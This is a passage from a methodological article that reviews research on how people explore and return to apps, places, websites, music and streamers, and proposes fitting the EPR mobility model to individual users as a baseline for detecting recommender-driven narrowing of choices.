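That calculation makes every interval too long, because it divides 20 weeks by additions that accumulated over six weeks or less. The study covered about 26 weeks, so the second 20-week window can start at most six weeks after the first. The calculation would be right if the windows did not overlap and each comparison covered 20 weeks of new behaviour, but two such windows would take up 40 weeks. The paper does not give the size of the step between windows. One week seems likely, because Alessandretti and colleagues used weekly steps and De Nadai and colleagues measured in weeks how long apps stayed in the set.

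| Group | Additions per step | Interval as reported | Interval if the step was six weeks | Interval if the step was one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App explorers | 0.72 | 28 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| App keepers | 0.04 | 500 weeks | 150 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Place explorers | 1.16 | 17 weeks | 5 weeks | 0.9 weeks |
| Place keepers | 0.11 | 181 weeks | 55 weeks | 9 weeks |

The reported intervals are probably about 20 times too long. One new regular place every 17 weeks is only about three a year, which is implausibly few for the most exploratory fifth of people if 30 to 50 a year is typical, as the earlier results on places suggest. With weekly steps, explorers would adopt about 60 a year and keepers about six, and the typical figure would fall between them.

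This correction does not change the comparison between groups, because the error multiplies every interval by the same amount. Explorers added apps 18 times as fast as keepers and places about ten times as fast. They also kept new apps for a smaller share of the windows, 60% on average against 77% for keepers. For new places, the averages were 40% and 61%.

Some of the gap between explorers and keepers comes from the sorting itself. Additions are rare in a six-month record, so the top fifth will include people who happened to have an eventful spring, perhaps because they moved house or bought a new phone, and the bottom fifth will include people who happened to have a quiet one. Both groups would probably be closer to the average if they were measured again the following year. The study also had no equivalent of Miritello and colleagues' six-month margins, so an app that someone opens only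 around their summer holiday looks newly adopted in June.

Changes in software can also look like changes of habit. In the supplement, De Nadai and colleagues report that the two apps that left people's sets most often were Samsung's keyboard and its Secure Folder, a locked storage area. Phone settings or updates are a likelier explanation than lost interest, and these raise the turnover of everyone whose phone they affect.

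Six months of records cannot show whether being an explorer is a lasting trait. *Long-Term Evolution of Email Networks* reports that people's email strategies remain stable over years, but it measures the share of a person's emails exchanged with contacts from the year before, not *R*. The distance-based classes are less stable. When Alessandretti and colleagues classified people again in each 20-week window, only 56% of the Lifelog users and 64% of the students fell into the same class at least three-quarters of the time.

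### How firm the 97% is

De Nadai and colleagues report that capacity for apps was stable for 97.3% of people, and capacity for places for 97.5%. They calculate each person's net gain, *G* = *A* − *D*, at each step, and count capacity as stable if the person's average gain, ignoring its sign, is no larger than the standard deviation of their gains.

This test is easy to pass. Suppose someone's capacity rises by one app in two weeks out of six and does not change in the other four. The average gain is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the person counts as stable. But if they started at 27 apps, they would have 29 after six weeks and, at that rate, 44 within a year. A more common test for a trend would compare the average with its standard error, which shrinks as the number of steps grows. Even that test would not detect much with so few steps and such similar windows.

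The windows also overlap so much that capacity can change only a little. In a 26-week record, 20-week windows one week apart share 19 weeks, and even the first and last windows share 14. An app that someone used twice in the shared weeks counts in both windows, even if they stopped using it afterwards.

The evidence is better for places. Alessandretti and colleagues had records long enough to compare windows that didn't overlap, and the population's average capacity still showed no trend. The share of individuals who pass the test is less robust. With 40-week windows, it fell to 27% among Lifelog users, although it stayed at 95% among the Danish students. So it is reasonably well established that the average number of regular places holds steady for a year or two. It is plausible that each person's number of regular apps also holds steady, but six months is too short to show it.

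### What the shuffling test shows

Limited time alone might restrict how many apps or places a person can keep up with. Both studies shuffled the records to try to rule this out. The local version puts the days in each person's history in random order. This preserves what the person does each day and how much time they have, but removes any slow change in routine. The global version builds artificial histories from the days of different people.

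Capacity also stayed constant in the shuffled records, because a random order removes any trend. A constant capacity is therefore not evidence of a limit on how many items a person can handle. The EPR model supports the same conclusion, because it produces a constant capacity without containing any such limit.

Real and shuffled capacity differed in level. Alessandretti and colleagues found that people's real capacity was typically at least 30% lower than it would be if time were the only constraint. De Nadai and colleagues compared the distributions of real and shuffled app capacity using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The statistic was 0.55 for local shuffling and 0.98 for global shuffling. They concluded that capacity is "an inherent property of human behaviour" and might reflect the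 limits of human cognition.

The global result is weak evidence, because someone who used a different stranger's phone every day would use a different range of apps from someone who always used the same phone.

The local result is more interesting, but it has a simpler explanation than a mental limit, which is that people use things in bursts. If someone opened an app on two days in each of the first two weeks of a 26-week record and never again, then in the true order the app counts as regular in the first two of the seven weekly windows and in none of the other five. After shuffling, each of the four days has a 20-in-26 chance of falling inside any given window, so the app counts as regular in that window about 96% of the time. Shuffling therefore raises capacity, even though the person opened the same apps on the same number of days.

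Local shuffling therefore shows that people have time each day for more regular items than they have at any one moment, and that real habits come and go. It doesn't show why habits end. A mental limit would produce that pattern, with each new item pushing out an old one, but changing needs would too, as when a student's term ends or a football season starts.

Alessandretti and colleagues had another reason to suspect a mental limit. People with more regular places also phoned and texted more people, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.54. Psychologists have long proposed a mental limit on the number of relationships a person can maintain. But friends also invite each other to places, which would produce the same correlation.

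If people can handle only about 27 apps, a recommender can change which ones they use but can't change the number for long. If they use about 27 only because that meets their current needs, a recommender could raise or lower the number. The shuffling test does not distinguish between these two explanations.

### Age, and whether one habit predicts another

The youngest adults, aged 18 to 24, had the most regular apps, and the number declined steadily with age. The number of regular places rose from about 20 in early adulthood to 26 in the late twenties, then mostly fell, with a plateau around the late forties. In app use, the share of explorers fell from about 28% in the youngest group to 19% in the oldest, while the share of keepers rose from 12% to 27%. The mix of profiles for places hardly varied with age.

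De Nadai and colleagues report a correlation of −0.99 between age and the adoption of new apps. A correlation this strong almost certainly describes the averages of age groups, and individuals within each group will vary far more. The study also compared people of different ages at one time, so it cannot separate the effect of growing older from the effect of having grown up before smartphones. Either way, if a service's users are ageing, the number of new apps or songs each person tries could fall without any change in its recommender.

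Exploring cities is only weakly linked to exploring apps, so a researcher could not reliably use someone's movements to predict how they would behave on a service without recommendations. People's capacities in the two domains had a correlation of 0.16, and their numbers of new apps and new places had a correlation of 0.11. In the supplement, 37% of app explorers were also place explorers, compared with 21% of app keepers. App keepers were no more likely to be place keepers than people with a middling *R* for apps, at 11% in both groups.

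De Nadai and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether someone was an explorer, a keeper or neither in one domain from their *R* in the other. Its micro-averaged F1, which is the share of people classified correctly when each person belongs to exactly one class, was 0.53 from apps to places and 0.54 from places to apps. The baseline was 0.44, which is what random guessing achieves if the classes hold 20%, 20% and 60% of people (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.44). But with those proportions, guessing "neither" for everyone would be right 60% of the time, more often than the classifier.

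The classifier does somewhat better on macro-averaged F1, which weights the three classes equally, scoring 0.39 against 0.33 for random guessing. It picks up some signal, but far too little to predict what a particular person would do. A baseline for someone's app or music choices has to come from their own record of using apps or playing music. If a recommender was already in use when that record began, the baseline includes its influence.

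## Whether browsing, listening and app use follow the same pattern

EPR can serve as a baseline for songs or apps only if people choose them roughly as they choose places, exploring less as the number they have tried grows and returning most often to old favourites. Researchers have looked for these patterns in web browsing, app use, Reddit posts and music. They usually find the same general patterns as in movement, but often with different parameter values.

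### Websites and phone towers

In *Scaling and correlation of human movements in cyberspace and physical space*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2014) tracked the same people's web browsing and physical movement for about a month. Each time a phone user in a major Chinese city opened a website, the log recorded the site and the tower that carried the connection. From 20,000 users, the researchers kept the 3,174 who had visited more than 50 websites and connected through more than 50 towers.

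For each person, they calculated the average number of visits per site, ⟨f⟩ = *n*/*S*, and the standard deviation σ of visits across sites. Across people, σ grew as ⟨f⟩^1.2 for both websites and towers. Choosing among sites at random would give an exponent of 0.5, and fixed preferences would give 1. A model with exploration and preferential return, in which people favour the sites they have visited most, gave about 1.2. When simulated people instead returned to known sites at random, the exponent fell to 1. This is good evidence that preferential return applies to websites.

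The result is much weaker evidence about exploration. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the chance of visiting a new site is $\rho n^{-\lambda}$, so it falls with the number of visits, *n*, instead of the number of distinct sites, *S*. The two versions are equivalent on average. In EPR, *S* grows as $n^{1/(1+\gamma)}$, so $S^{-\gamma}$ falls as $n^{-\gamma/(1+\gamma)}$, and a γ of 0.21 corresponds to a λ of 0.17. But the model produced an exponent of about 1.2 for a wide range of λ, up to 0.6, so the exponent cannot establish how fast exploration declines. With ρ = 0.6, the chance that the thousandth visit is to a new site is about 18% at λ = 0.17 and 1% at λ = 0.6.

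Zhao and colleagues also found that people who made many visits per website made many visits per tower, and suggested that behaviour in one setting could predict behaviour in the other. However, each log entry counts as a visit in both records, so both averages use the same total number of visits, *n*. Someone with 5,000 entries will tend to score higher on both than someone with 500, even if their curiosity about websites is unrelated to their curiosity about places. De Nadai and colleagues logged apps and places separately and found only weak correlations. *Human Mobility* (2017), a review of the field, warns that phone browsing overrepresents web activities such as fact-finding and communication.

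Hazarie and colleagues tested exploration more directly. Their web data covered 1.2 million visits by 519 people between 2010 and 2014. They excluded redirects and embedded content, which people do not open deliberately, and treated all the pages of a website as one item. Web users reached about ten times as many distinct sites as check-in users reached places in a comparable period. But when distinct sites or places were plotted against the number of visits, the two curves nearly coincided. The growth exponents of 0.8 for websites and 0.85 for check-ins imply γ values of about 0.25 and 0.18, on either side of the 0.21 that Song and colleagues measured. The number of other sites or places people visited before returning to a given one also followed the same form of distribution online and offline.

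The pattern predates today's personalised feeds. *The dynamics of personal territories on the web* (2009) used traffic from two large panels of French internet users, recorded between 2000 and 2006. Each person kept visiting new sites, but their browsing still centred on familiar ones.

Web users also seem to divide into returners and explorers. *Returners and Explorers Dichotomy in Web Browsing Behavior* (Barbosa Filho, de Lima Neto and colleagues, 2016) applied an approach from mobility research to browsing. According to *Human Mobility*, the complete browsing histories of 582 people showed a split very similar to the one among travellers. But ordinary browsing has no distances, so the web classes cannot mean quite the same thing as classes based on a traveller's range.

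Two activities can also have similar counts of distinct items but different routes between those items. *Tracing the Attention of Moving Citizens* (Wu and Wang, 2016) used phone data from 100,000 people in a Chinese city and found that the network of movement between places differed structurally from the network of attention online. EPR's formula for the number of distinct items does not depend on such routes, but a rule for choosing the next new item might.

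### Apps and online communities

In the six-month app study, De Nadai and colleagues found that the number of distinct apps a person had used grew with time as $t^{0.41}$, compared with $t^{0.64}$ for places. Over a period ten times as long, a person would use about 2.6 times as many apps and visit 4.4 times as many places. This surprised the researchers, because installing an app usually takes less effort than going somewhere new. Use was similarly concentrated, with the top two apps and the top two places each accounting for more than 40% of the time. Beyond the first few apps, use fell off faster than Zipf's law predicts.

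Growth over time can't be compared directly with EPR's growth per choice, but the totals allow a rough check. The preprint reports about a billion launches by 415,000 users, or about 2,400 each, and an average of 27 different apps per user. With the parameters measured for places, EPR predicts about 480 distinct items after 2,400 choices. To get 27 with the same γ, ρ would need to be about 0.02 instead of 0.6.

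This is unsurprising, because people usually open an app to do something specific, such as answer a message, and seldom consider a new app when they do. Much of their exploration happens inside apps, which launch counts don't measure.

*Life in the Matrix* (Hu, Luo and Liu, 2018) studied Reddit, where people can move between communities without installing anything. It treated each community as a place and each post as a visit. Among 4.6 million users in the first three months of 2016, the number of distinct communities a user had posted in grew with time as $t^{0.4}$. Visits followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.12, close to the 1.2 found for physical places, and returns to a community peaked every 24 hours.

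Their longer histories fit EPR less well. Hu and colleagues studied about 69,000 people who had each posted more than 1,000 times before leaving Reddit, and divided each history into 20 stages with equal numbers of posts. They used a statistical method to extract three typical patterns and assigned each person to the closest. About 25,000 people kept to a few communities throughout, and 13,000 explored early and settled later. The largest group, about 31,000 people, started with a few communities and explored more over time.

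Part of the conflict with EPR may come from how Hu and colleagues measured exploration. They counted every post, including repeat posts, to communities the person had not visited in earlier stages. If someone joins one new community and makes 40 of the stage's 50 posts there, exploration is 80% by this measure, but the new-item rate is only 2%. Some of the apparent late explorers may therefore have switched favourites. That would still contradict EPR, in which early favourites keep their lead, but the error would be in its return rule rather than its exploration rule.

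### Four years of listening on Spotify

The most detailed evidence comes from music. In *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, Mok, Way and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 8 billion streams by 100,000 US premium subscribers from 2016 to 2019. They included only people aged 18 to 65 at the start who were active and subscribed every month, and ignored streams shorter than 30 seconds. These users resembled a broader sample of premium users in age, activity and the share of streams that went to distinct tracks.

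A track counted as a discovery the first time it appeared in a person's record. After 10,000 streams, the average listener had discovered 2,668 tracks. Someone picking at random from a fixed library of that size would have heard about 85% of it by the 5,000th stream and found little new after that. Real listeners discovered tracks more slowly over time, as replays took up more of their listening, but their totals did not level off.

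EPR predicts this shape, but its counts are too low. With the parameters for places, the model gives 1,550 distinct items after 10,000 choices, and even at the maximum ρ of 1 it gives only about 2,370. Songs therefore need a lower γ, around 0.12 if ρ stays at 0.6. The Spotify study's fitted exponents don't give a usable γ because they are negative. Negative exponents would make a growing count level off, which contradicts both the study's curves and the researchers' reading of them.

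Many users had joined Spotify before 2016, so old favourites inflate the early part of these curves, as they do in the phone records. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) reports that the usual growth law fits individual histories, including those from the music service Last.fm, only after an initial phase in which most items are new. Researchers who fit a curve to a short record may mostly be measuring that phase. One remedy is to set aside the start of the record. In *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), Moscati, Afchar and colleagues used six months of listening on the streaming service Deezer to establish what each person already knew before looking for newly discovered kinds of music.

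In EPR, the chance of exploring changes only as the list grows, so it should be almost the same from one week to the next. Mok and colleagues found much more variation. They measured the interquartile range of each user's weekly discovery rates (the spread of the middle half of the weeks). Medians ranged from 13 percentage points in the youngest age group to 22 in the oldest. When they shuffled the order of each person's tracks, the medians fell to between 9 and 14 points, and only 12% of people had steadier discovery in their real record than in their shuffled one. Weeks of heavy discovery also tended to follow one another. A run of several quiet weeks is therefore weak evidence that anything has narrowed a person's choices, and it will look more unusual than it is if judged by EPR's standard deviation.

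Discovery of older music peaked around Christmas, especially among older listeners. In December, Christmas music made up 2.8% of discoveries in the youngest group and 6.6% in the oldest. In January, it made up less than 0.2% in every group. Comparing someone's listening in December and January would therefore show a fall in discovery of older tracks that the recommender did not cause.

Listeners aged 18 to 24 discovered the least music and replayed the most. Distinct tracks made up 16% of their streams over the four years, compared with about 25% among those over 35. The difference between age groups disappeared for tracks released from 2014 onwards, which suggests that younger listeners were mainly less interested in older music. The youngest adults adopted the most apps, so how age relates to exploration depends on the activity.

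Mok and colleagues then separated programmed from organic listening. In programmed listening, the platform selects the music through recommendations, algorithmic radio and curated playlists. In organic listening, people search for music or play it from playlists made by users. Over the first two years, the discovery rate fell in organic listening, while discovery of newer, programmed music stayed flat.

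Mok and colleagues divided both kinds of discovery by all of a person's streams, so the organic discovery rate can fall just because organic listening makes up less of the total. Suppose a fifth of someone's organic streams are discoveries throughout, while organic listening drops from 80% to 60% of their streams. Their organic discovery rate then falls from 16% to 12%, although they are just as likely to try something new when choosing for themselves. A falling rate therefore doesn't establish that people left to themselves stop exploring, or that the recommender keeps them exploring. The absolute number of discoveries was also stable after the first year, except for older music, so some of the fall in the rate reflects more replays rather than fewer new tracks.

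The flat programmed rate does mean that Spotify's overall discovery curve already includes the platform's contribution, and so would any γ fitted to it.

Exploring more tracks was only weakly related to hearing more varied music. To measure variety, Mok and colleagues placed tracks in a 40-dimensional space, with tracks that often share playlists close together, and calculated how widely each person's listening was spread. Over the four years, the correlation between discovery and diversity was 0.19, so either measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. From week to week, the correlation was 0.15 between diversity and turnover, the share of streams going to tracks the person had not played the week before. Older listeners explored more but within a smaller musical range, like someone who keeps looking for unfamiliar film soundtracks.

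### Travel, new releases and things people use once

Visiting an unfamiliar café takes time and money, while trying an unfamiliar song takes only a few seconds. Hazarie and colleagues' comparison suggests that the demands of travel mainly slow people down, since web users discovered far more per month than travelers but about the same amount per visit. This supports using a baseline that counts choices. But the number of different apps people use grows slowly, which shows that easy access is not enough to make people explore, and the gap between songs and apps is far larger than the one between websites and places.

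The supply of new items matters too. In EPR, there is always somewhere new to go, but the exploration rate depends only on how many items a person already knows, not on how many have just appeared. In the Spotify data, discovery declined for music released before 2014, a fixed catalogue, but held up better for newer music, whose catalogue grew throughout the study. If a label releases an unusual number of good albums one spring, listeners' new-item rates could rise without any change in their habits or in the recommender.

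The analogy is weakest for things people seldom choose twice. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) reports that the number of different Wikipedia articles a person edits grows linearly with their total number of edits. In EPR's terms, γ is zero, so exploration never slows. News stories and short videos are likely to behave similarly, because news dates quickly and few people rewatch a clip. The preferential return rule would then rarely apply.

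### Videos, channels and topics

Researchers can often recover the balance between returning and exploring by counting a unit larger than a single video or page, such as a whole website. *Off the Beaten Tracks*, a study of web revisiting, cites a 1995 experiment in which 58% of page visits were to pages the person had seen before. The share would be higher for whole websites, because a new page is often on a familiar site.

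Suppose someone watches 120 short videos in a day. The same viewing gives three very different results:

| Item | Views that went to an item for the first time | New-item rate |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 118 | 98% |
| Channel | 36 | 30% |
| Topic | 0 | 0% |

Now suppose the platform starts to favour channels the viewer already watches, and only 12 of the next day's 120 views go to new channels. The new-item rate for channels drops from 30% to 10%, but the rate for videos can stay at 98%, so counting only videos would miss the change.

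Topics have the opposite problem, because people can run out of new ones. If a platform sorts its videos into 20 topics and someone has watched videos from all 20, their new-topic rate must be zero. EPR with the parameters for places would still predict 32% because it assumes an unlimited supply of new topics, so a researcher would mistake running out of topics for narrowing. The most suitable level is one at which people regularly return to old items and still have plenty of new ones to find. For video, that will usually be the channel or creator.

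Evidence from live streaming supports this choice. *User Exploration and Exploitation Behavior Under the Influence of Real-time Interactions* (Matsui, Fujikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 million users of Pococha, a Japanese service, using 584 million viewing records from 2020 and 2021 and counting streamers as items. In the first two months after joining, more than 70% of a typical user's viewing went to streamers they had never watched before. The share then fell and settled at around 40% after about 24 weeks.

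A lasting plateau would conflict with EPR, in which exploration falls indefinitely. With γ = 0.21, an exploration rate of 40% should fall to about 31% once a viewer has made four times as many choices. But a plateau could also arise because viewers can watch a favourite streamer only while that person is live, and at other times have to try someone else or leave. The share of viewing that went to new streamers varied by about ten percentage points between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., following changes in the number of viewers per streamer with a lag of about three hours. The average may also hide changes in who is left, if people who never find a favourite are more likely to quit.

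Matsui and colleagues ran the same analysis on Last.fm and found that the new-item rate settled sooner than on Pococha, at about 25%. They suggest that real-time interaction explains some of the difference. However, they counted tracks on Last.fm and people on Pococha, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Many new tracks are by familiar artists, so counting artists instead would lower the Last.fm rate and widen the gap between the two services.

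Even within music, discovery looks different at the level of tracks than at the level of genres. Moscati and colleagues grouped Deezer's tracks into clusters that roughly match genres and examined how people entered a cluster that was new to them. Listeners tended to start with its more popular tracks, which were also less typical of the genre, and moved towards less popular and more typical ones as they continued. Each of these plays is a discovery at the track level, but only the first is a discovery at the genre level, and it is likely to be one of the more popular tracks.

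## How to turn the model into a baseline

The values of ρ and γ measured for places do not apply to songs or apps, so a baseline has to come from a person's own choices on the service being studied. No published study appears to have fitted EPR to each user of a platform, simulated what that user would have chosen next and compared the result with the platform's log. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have published separately.

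The closest modelling precedent is *One rule does not fit all*, in which Napoli, Karsai and Moro (2024) gave each of 51,648 phone users in the Boston area a personal ρ and compared each user with a simulated counterpart that had the same ρ. Their data cover visits to places, with no recommender to test. For data, the closest precedent is *Follow the guides*, in which Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) analysed 51 million plays by 8,639 Deezer subscribers in France. Each play carried a label showing how the listener had reached the song. They compared groups of listeners who had played similar amounts of music, but did not predict what any one listener would do. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) includes a recommender that retrains on the visits it influences, but only in simulation.

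### Deciding what to count

A researcher should choose the item level before looking at any results, since the same log can show narrowing for channels but not for videos. The level also affects γ. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* reports that in pooled Last.fm records, the number of distinct items grew with an exponent of 0.68 for lyrics (in effect, songs) and 0.56 for artists. By EPR's formula, these exponents give a γ of about 0.47 for songs and 0.79 for artists, so a value fitted to songs would make a poor baseline for artists.

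The analysis also needs a rule for immediate repeats. Hazarie and colleagues dropped consecutive visits to the same place or website. Under that rule, a twelve-track album by an unfamiliar artist counts as one choice of a new artist, rather than one new choice followed by eleven returns. Either rule is defensible, but they can give different results. If a service starts queuing more songs by whoever is already playing, the new-artist rate will fall when repeats are counted but hardly change when they are dropped.

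The researcher then measures time by the number of choices instead of by date. For example, they compare a listener's 363rd to 562nd choices with the baseline for those 200 choices, whether the listener made them in a week or a season.

### Finding choices with little recommendation

The ideal record starts before the service had a recommender, or comes from users whom the platform randomly assigned to go without one. Otherwise, the researcher must rely on labels that separate recommended choices from the rest.

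One public dataset with such labels is *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 11 months of activity by a million users of Yandex's music service. Each event has a timestamp and a flag for whether the listener found the track independently or through a recommendation, and separate files link tracks to artists and albums. Recommendations account for 48.7% of the 4.65 billion listens. The average user has about 4,650 listens, which is plenty for fitting a personal baseline. The sample includes only people who were still active after the first ten months, so it leaves out anyone who got bored and quit before then.

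The labels describe how someone reached a song this time, not how they first found it. Villermet and colleagues point out that a listener may add a recommended song to a personal playlist, after which every play from that playlist counts as organic. The recommender may also play songs the listener already knew.

This makes it hard to say which organic choices are new. Suppose a listener discovers 30 artists through recommendations and later searches for each of them. If the researcher looks only at organic plays, all 30 artists count as discoveries, which overstates how much the listener explores unaided. If the researcher looks at all plays, the searches count as returns, which can understate it because the listener might have found some of those artists anyway. It seems best to run the analysis both ways and trust only results that hold in both.

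A more serious bias arises if people search for their favourites and leave discovery to the recommender. Their organic choices would then show little exploration, and a baseline fitted to them would be too low to reveal narrowing. In the Deezer data, listeners who chose nearly everything themselves played fewer distinct songs than equally active listeners who used more recommendations. Recommendations may broaden listening, or people who want variety may use them more. It is therefore risky to use organic listeners as a baseline for everyone else.

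### Estimating ρ and γ

With γ given, Napoli and colleagues calculate a person's ρ from two totals, the number of distinct places *S* and the number of visits *N*:

$$\rho = \frac{S^{1+\gamma}}{(1+\gamma)N}$$

This is EPR's growth formula solved for ρ. Someone who has chosen 100 distinct items in 362 choices has a ρ of 0.60 if γ is 0.21. But the same totals fit a ρ of 0.43 with a γ of 0.12, or a ρ of 0.85 with a γ of 0.30. To estimate both parameters, the researcher has to use when each new item appeared in the sequence of choices.

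Let $x_i$ be 1 if choice *i* went to a new item and 0 if it was a return, and let $S_i$ be the number of items the person knew just before it. The model gives the choice a probability $p_i = \rho S_i^{-\gamma}$ of being new, so the likelihood of the whole record is

$$L(\rho,\gamma) = \prod_i p_i^{x_i}(1-p_i)^{1-x_i}.$$

The best estimates are the values of ρ and γ that make *L* largest. For the person with 100 items in 362 choices, the standard error on γ would be about 0.09, so a record that short is barely enough to distinguish a γ of 0.12 from one of 0.30.

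The usual solution is to give everyone the same γ but a personal ρ. Napoli and colleagues used a γ of 0.22. On a new service, the researcher should estimate the shared γ and each person's ρ together. Plotting the new-item rate against *S* for all users combined would underestimate γ. Only people who explore a lot reach 500 items, so they raise the right-hand end of the curve and make exploration seem to decline more slowly than it does for any one person.

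To keep old favourites from counting as discoveries, the researcher can use an opening stretch only to fill in the list of known items and begin fitting after it. If the list grows from $S_0$ to $S_1$ over the next *m* choices, the formula for ρ becomes

$$\rho = \frac{S_1^{1+\gamma}-S_0^{1+\gamma}}{(1+\gamma)m}.$$

### Simulating what comes next

A person who knows $S_0$ items should, after *m* more choices, know about

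$$S = \left[S_0^{1+\gamma} + (1+\gamma)\rho m\right]^{1/(1+\gamma)}.$$

This gives the expected number of new items but not the range that luck would produce, or the pattern of returns. The researcher can estimate both by simulating the person's choices. Each run starts from the person's real list of items and visit counts, draws a plausible value of ρ to account for error in the estimate, and then applies the two EPR rules *m* times. After a few thousand runs, the middle 95% of the results forms an error band for each quantity, such as *S*, the new-item rate or the share of choices going to the top five items.

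Predicting how many new items a person will choose is the same statistical problem as predicting how many unseen species the next batch of specimens will contain, which ecologists have long studied. *Gaussian credible intervals in Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen* (Contardi, 2025) derives error bands for this number without simulation, using a model called the Pitman–Yor process. In that model, every new item makes further new items more likely, whereas in EPR it makes them less likely. A person who chooses many new items early therefore tends to keep choosing more of them than other people do, which widens the bands.

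Before testing the recommender, the researcher should check the bands on a second period with little recommendation. If a fifth of the people in that period fall outside the 95% bands, the bands are too narrow to use. This seems likely, because Napoli and colleagues found that chance could not explain the largest departures from EPR in any of the 11 US metropolitan areas they studied.

### An invented listener

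If an invented listener has ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.21, and artists are counted as items, the model predicts about 61 new artists in the first 200 choices, starting from an empty list. By choice 362, the listener knows 100 artists, and the next 200 choices add about 44 more. The model predicts this fall from 61 to 44 for someone whose habits have not changed, so the fall is not narrowing.

Suppose the platform introduces a recommender at choice 362 and the next 200 choices include only 30 new artists. If the choices are independent and both parameters are known exactly, the expected number is 43.8, with a standard deviation of 5.65. The result is about 2.4 standard deviations below this baseline, and a number that low would occur by chance roughly once in a hundred times.

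For one listener, that looks like fairly good evidence of narrowing. But on a platform with 10,000 identical listeners, about a hundred would fall that low even if the recommender had no effect, so a researcher who searches the log for striking cases will find them. The average shortfall across all listeners is much more informative. If it were 14 artists, luck could not explain it, and any remaining doubts would be about the baseline.

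### Bursts and uncertain parameters

The figure of 2.4 assumes that the researcher knows ρ, but in practice the researcher has to estimate it. An estimate from the listener's first 362 choices has a standard error of about 0.05, which moves the expected number of new artists up or down by about 3.7. Combining this uncertainty with chance variation raises the standard deviation to 6.8.

Discoveries also tend to come in bursts. Suppose someone always plays three songs from each unfamiliar album, and the researcher counts each song as a new item. The 44 new items then come from only about 15 separate decisions to explore, so chance affects the total more than it would if each item came from its own decision.

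| Assumptions (γ = 0.21 throughout) | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations | Chance of so low a number by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, ρ known | 5.65 | 2.4 | 1% |
| Independent choices, ρ estimated | 6.8 | 2.0 | 2% |
| New items in threes, ρ known | 9.0 | 1.5 | 6% |
| New items in threes, ρ estimated | 10.8 | 1.3 | 10% |

In the last row, the same 30 new items are hardly remarkable. The choice of γ adds more uncertainty. If we refit ρ for each γ so that the listener still reaches 100 items at choice 362, the model predicts 48 new items in the next 200 choices when γ is 0.12 and 40 when γ is 0.30. The shortfall could therefore be 18 or 10, depending on γ, which can barely be estimated from one person's record.

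People do explore in bursts. Napoli and colleagues counted the moves between one new place and the next. Under EPR, the average should be $S^{\gamma}/\rho$, or about 4.4 moves for someone with our listener's parameters and 100 known places. Among people with similar values of ρ, the model fitted those with more bunched discoveries less well. Runs of new places included more museums, coffee shops and shops than people's usual visits.

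Sometimes the cause of a burst is known. In *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration*, Kim, Askin and Evans (2023) studied 44,794 Deezer users in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. For each month, they measured how far a person's listening had moved from the previous six months, based on song similarity. Listening moved further when people travelled further from home. It also moved more in South Africa during the strict lockdown of 2020 than in Australia over the same weeks, where restrictions were milder. This measures change in taste, not the new-item rate, but the two could easily rise together. If the baseline period includes a summer of travel, the estimated ρ will be too high and an ordinary autumn will look like narrowing.

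In EPR, longer records shrink the error relative to the total, because the variance of *S* grows roughly in proportion to *S*. But *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (Santoro, Petri and Tria, 2025) describes systems in which the variance in the number of novelties grows roughly as the square of the mean, so the error remains about the same percentage of the total however long the record. The paper's sequences, which include Last.fm plays and Twitter hashtags, pool the activity of many people, so the result may not hold for individuals. It is still a reason to test EPR's narrow bands before relying on them.

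A practical remedy is to measure how far people's new-item counts deviate from the baseline in the second low-recommendation stretch, and to widen the bands until they cover those deviations. One width may not suit everybody, because in the movement data EPR fitted less well for people with lower incomes and for people whose days centered on offices and factories. If the same holds on a platform, uniform bands would produce more false alarms for some groups of users than for others.

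### What different departures from the baseline would mean

A recommender could change someone's choices in several ways, and some of them are not narrowing.

| Departure | How it would appear | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ρ | The new-item rate is lower by the same proportion at every *S* | The person explores less at every stage |
| Higher γ | The new-item rate falls further below the baseline as *S* grows | Exploration fades sooner |
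| Returns more concentrated than past visits predict | Favourites get more of the returns than their share of past choices | Choices become more uneven, which is not narrowing by itself |
| Smaller capacity | Fewer regular items in windows with equal numbers of choices | The range in current use is narrower |
| Stable capacity with different contents | As many regular items, but less overlap with the earlier set than expected | The person has swapped items without narrowing |

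A lower ρ is hard to distinguish from a higher γ. For the listener who found 30 new artists instead of 44, ρ could have fallen from 0.60 to 0.41, or γ could have risen from 0.21 to 0.29. Both changes fit because *S* grew only from 100 to 130, and the effect of γ differs clearly from that of ρ only over much larger changes in *S*. Even at 1,000 artists, the new-item rate would be 9.5% with the lower ρ and 8.0% with the higher γ. For most users, a researcher can tell that exploration fell but not which parameter changed.

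To test for concentrated returns, the researcher can adapt a method from Napoli and colleagues. At every return, they recorded each known place's share of past visits and whether the person went there. They then sorted the shares into 20 bands and compared the predicted and actual frequencies in each. If artists with about 30% of a listener's past plays receive 40% of the returns, the listener favours them more than EPR predicts. EPR itself makes choices more uneven over time, so a rising Gini coefficient would not be enough to show this. People also visit the same place several times in a row without any recommender, so the researcher should compare the departure from EPR with the same person's departure during the baseline stretch.

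Capacity is normally measured over a fixed length of time, such as the 20 weeks that De Nadai and colleagues used for apps. Someone who starts listening twice as much will probably have more regular artists in 20 weeks, even if the recommender has narrowed their range relative to how much they listen. Measuring capacity over a fixed number of choices avoids this problem.

A change in contents also needs a baseline, because people replace their regular items anyway. *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* used the Jaccard index to compare people's sets of regular places at different times. Overlap fell as a power of the time between them, with an exponent of −0.15 for users of the Lifelog app and −0.31 for Danish students. A gap ten times as long therefore meant about 30% less overlap for the Lifelog users and about 50% less for the students. Only a decline faster than the person's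 usual one would suggest that something had sped up the turnover. A slower decline could mean that the service keeps returning people to the same favourites. The simulation for this test should use the version of EPR with limited memory, because old favourites never fade in plain EPR.

### Separate baselines for explorers and keepers

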